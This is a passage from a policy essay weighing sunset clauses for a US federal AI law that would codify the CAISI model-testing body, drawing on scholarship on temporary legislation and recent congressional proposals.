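Congress can reduce the danger of locking in a bad design by adding a sunset clause, which ends a policy unless a later Congress votes to renew it. Posner and Vermeule call sunset clauses the mirror image of entrenching clauses, which prevent a later legislature from voting to end a policy.

Congress has set end dates on laws since it first met. *Temporary Legislation* (Gersen 2007) recounts Alexander Hamilton's defense of the Constitution's two-year limit on army funding. He argued that legislators would have to reconsider the army regularly and vote in front of their constituents, while the opposition warned the public of any abuse. The first Congress put an end date on an import tax after Elbridge Gerry, a representative from Massachusetts, argued that without one the president or a single chamber could block repeal.

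Gerry's argument explains why Gersen thinks temporary laws favour Congress over the president. The president can veto the repeal of a permanent law, but needs Congress to vote again to keep a temporary one. Gersen considers temporary laws especially suitable for newly recognized risks, because legislators can learn more before deciding whether to renew them. He concedes that such laws may pass more easily than permanent ones and receive less scrutiny at renewal.

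In *Lasting Legislation*, Kysar (2011) doubts that legislators use the information. She argues that repeated deadlines let members of Congress extract favours from interest groups that want an extension, and make it harder for businesses and agencies to plan. American tax law had more than a hundred sunset provisions early this century, up from fewer than two dozen in the early 1990s. These provisions often made tax cuts look cheaper than they were. Kysar recommends a presumption against temporary laws, but a weaker one for emergencies and experiments.

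Fagan and Faure (2011) reply in *The Role of Lawmakers, Lobbyists, and Scholars in the Normative Evaluation* that her case is convincing for taxes but that she applies it too broadly. The disagreement is smaller for AI, because almost anyone would call a first law on frontier models an experiment.

Supporters of sunset clauses often point to Texas, where state agencies close on a set date unless the legislature continues them. A commission reviews each agency beforehand. The Knee Regulatory Research Center's *There Goes the Sun* (2026) reports that one round of reviews produced 100 proposed changes to statutes and 106 instructions to managers, with estimated net savings of $135 million over five years. Savings are a poor measure of a safety agency, but the reviews show that a deadline can make a legislature reconsider an agency's design.

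A deadline has this effect only if it is credible. Quandt argues in *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* that sunset laws work best when expiry is a real threat and renewal is not automatic. The same threat makes a safety body fragile, as the repeated lapses of the 2015 law on sharing cyber threat information showed. A post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy supports temporary legislation as a way to keep statutes up to date, but opposes a sunset for every existing law because people rely on some of them.

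*The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* argues that renewal of a temporary policy depends less on the policy itself than on the permanent policy that would apply after it expires, and on whether key legislators can accept that permanent policy. Developers would have a reason to seek renewal of a federal AI law if its expiry brought strict state laws back into force. If its expiry left no rules, developers that disliked the law would only have to wait for it to lapse.

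A sunset clause may still be worth accepting if it wins votes. Suppose that, in the model, an end date in year 8 raises the statute's chance of passing from 40 to 60 percent because doubtful senators see it as a trial. If Congress then has a 50 percent chance of renewing the law, expected working years over 12 years rise from 2.9 to 3.5. The clause would increase expected working years as long as the chance of renewal was above about 14 percent.

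Congress could also set different end dates for different parts of a law. It could make the testing body and its duty to publish permanent, require a review of the technical definitions every two or three years, and let the strongest power, the power to suspend models, expire unless renewed. A president who wanted to keep that power would then have to justify it to Congress, but a missed renewal deadline would not close the testing body.

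### Current advice on sequence and timing

Officials who agree that Congress should codify CAISI may still want different institutions. MeriTalk reports that Kratsios, the White House science adviser, called codification an important part of the administration's AI agenda but wanted the centre to focus on standards. Obernolte considers its model evaluations essential to giving other regulators the tools they need. If Congress followed Kratsios's advice closely, the statute could make CAISI more durable but weaken its claim to test dangerous models.

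In September, Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, suggested that Congress could start with disclosure, transparency and outside audits, which he said already had support from both large developers and safety advocates, according to Saxena. Starting there would make it more likely that something passes soon, but it would postpone harder disputes. Others think such compromises are too weak. When Obernolte and Trahan published their broader draft in June, a safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, Roll Call reports.

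Some Democrats have proposed other routes. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a House draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI systems to sue developers. On the same day, the senior Democrat on the Senate commerce committee published a framework for catastrophic AI risks. A right to sue would depend less on an agency's staff and budget than model testing does, so a hostile president would find it harder to neglect. But most lawsuits follow an injury, so they are a poor substitute for testing a model before release.

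Critics in both parties also objected that Trump challenged state laws before Congress had agreed on a replacement. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) reports that many governors, legislators and civil society groups questioned the legal basis of his December 2025 order. On this view, a president may use an order to start federal work while Congress deliberates, but not to displace state laws.

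Crowell & Moring expect openings for bipartisan AI bills in the new Congress, but think divided government makes their scope and timing uncertain. That uncertainty favours putting each measure on its own schedule. The administration could resume publishing CAISI's assessments at once, because it needs no new authority. Congress could pass a short bill protecting testing and publication as soon as sixty senators and the president would accept one, without waiting for agreement on state laws. Powers to delay or suspend a model need more debate, and legislators could use the published assessments to decide how far those powers should go.
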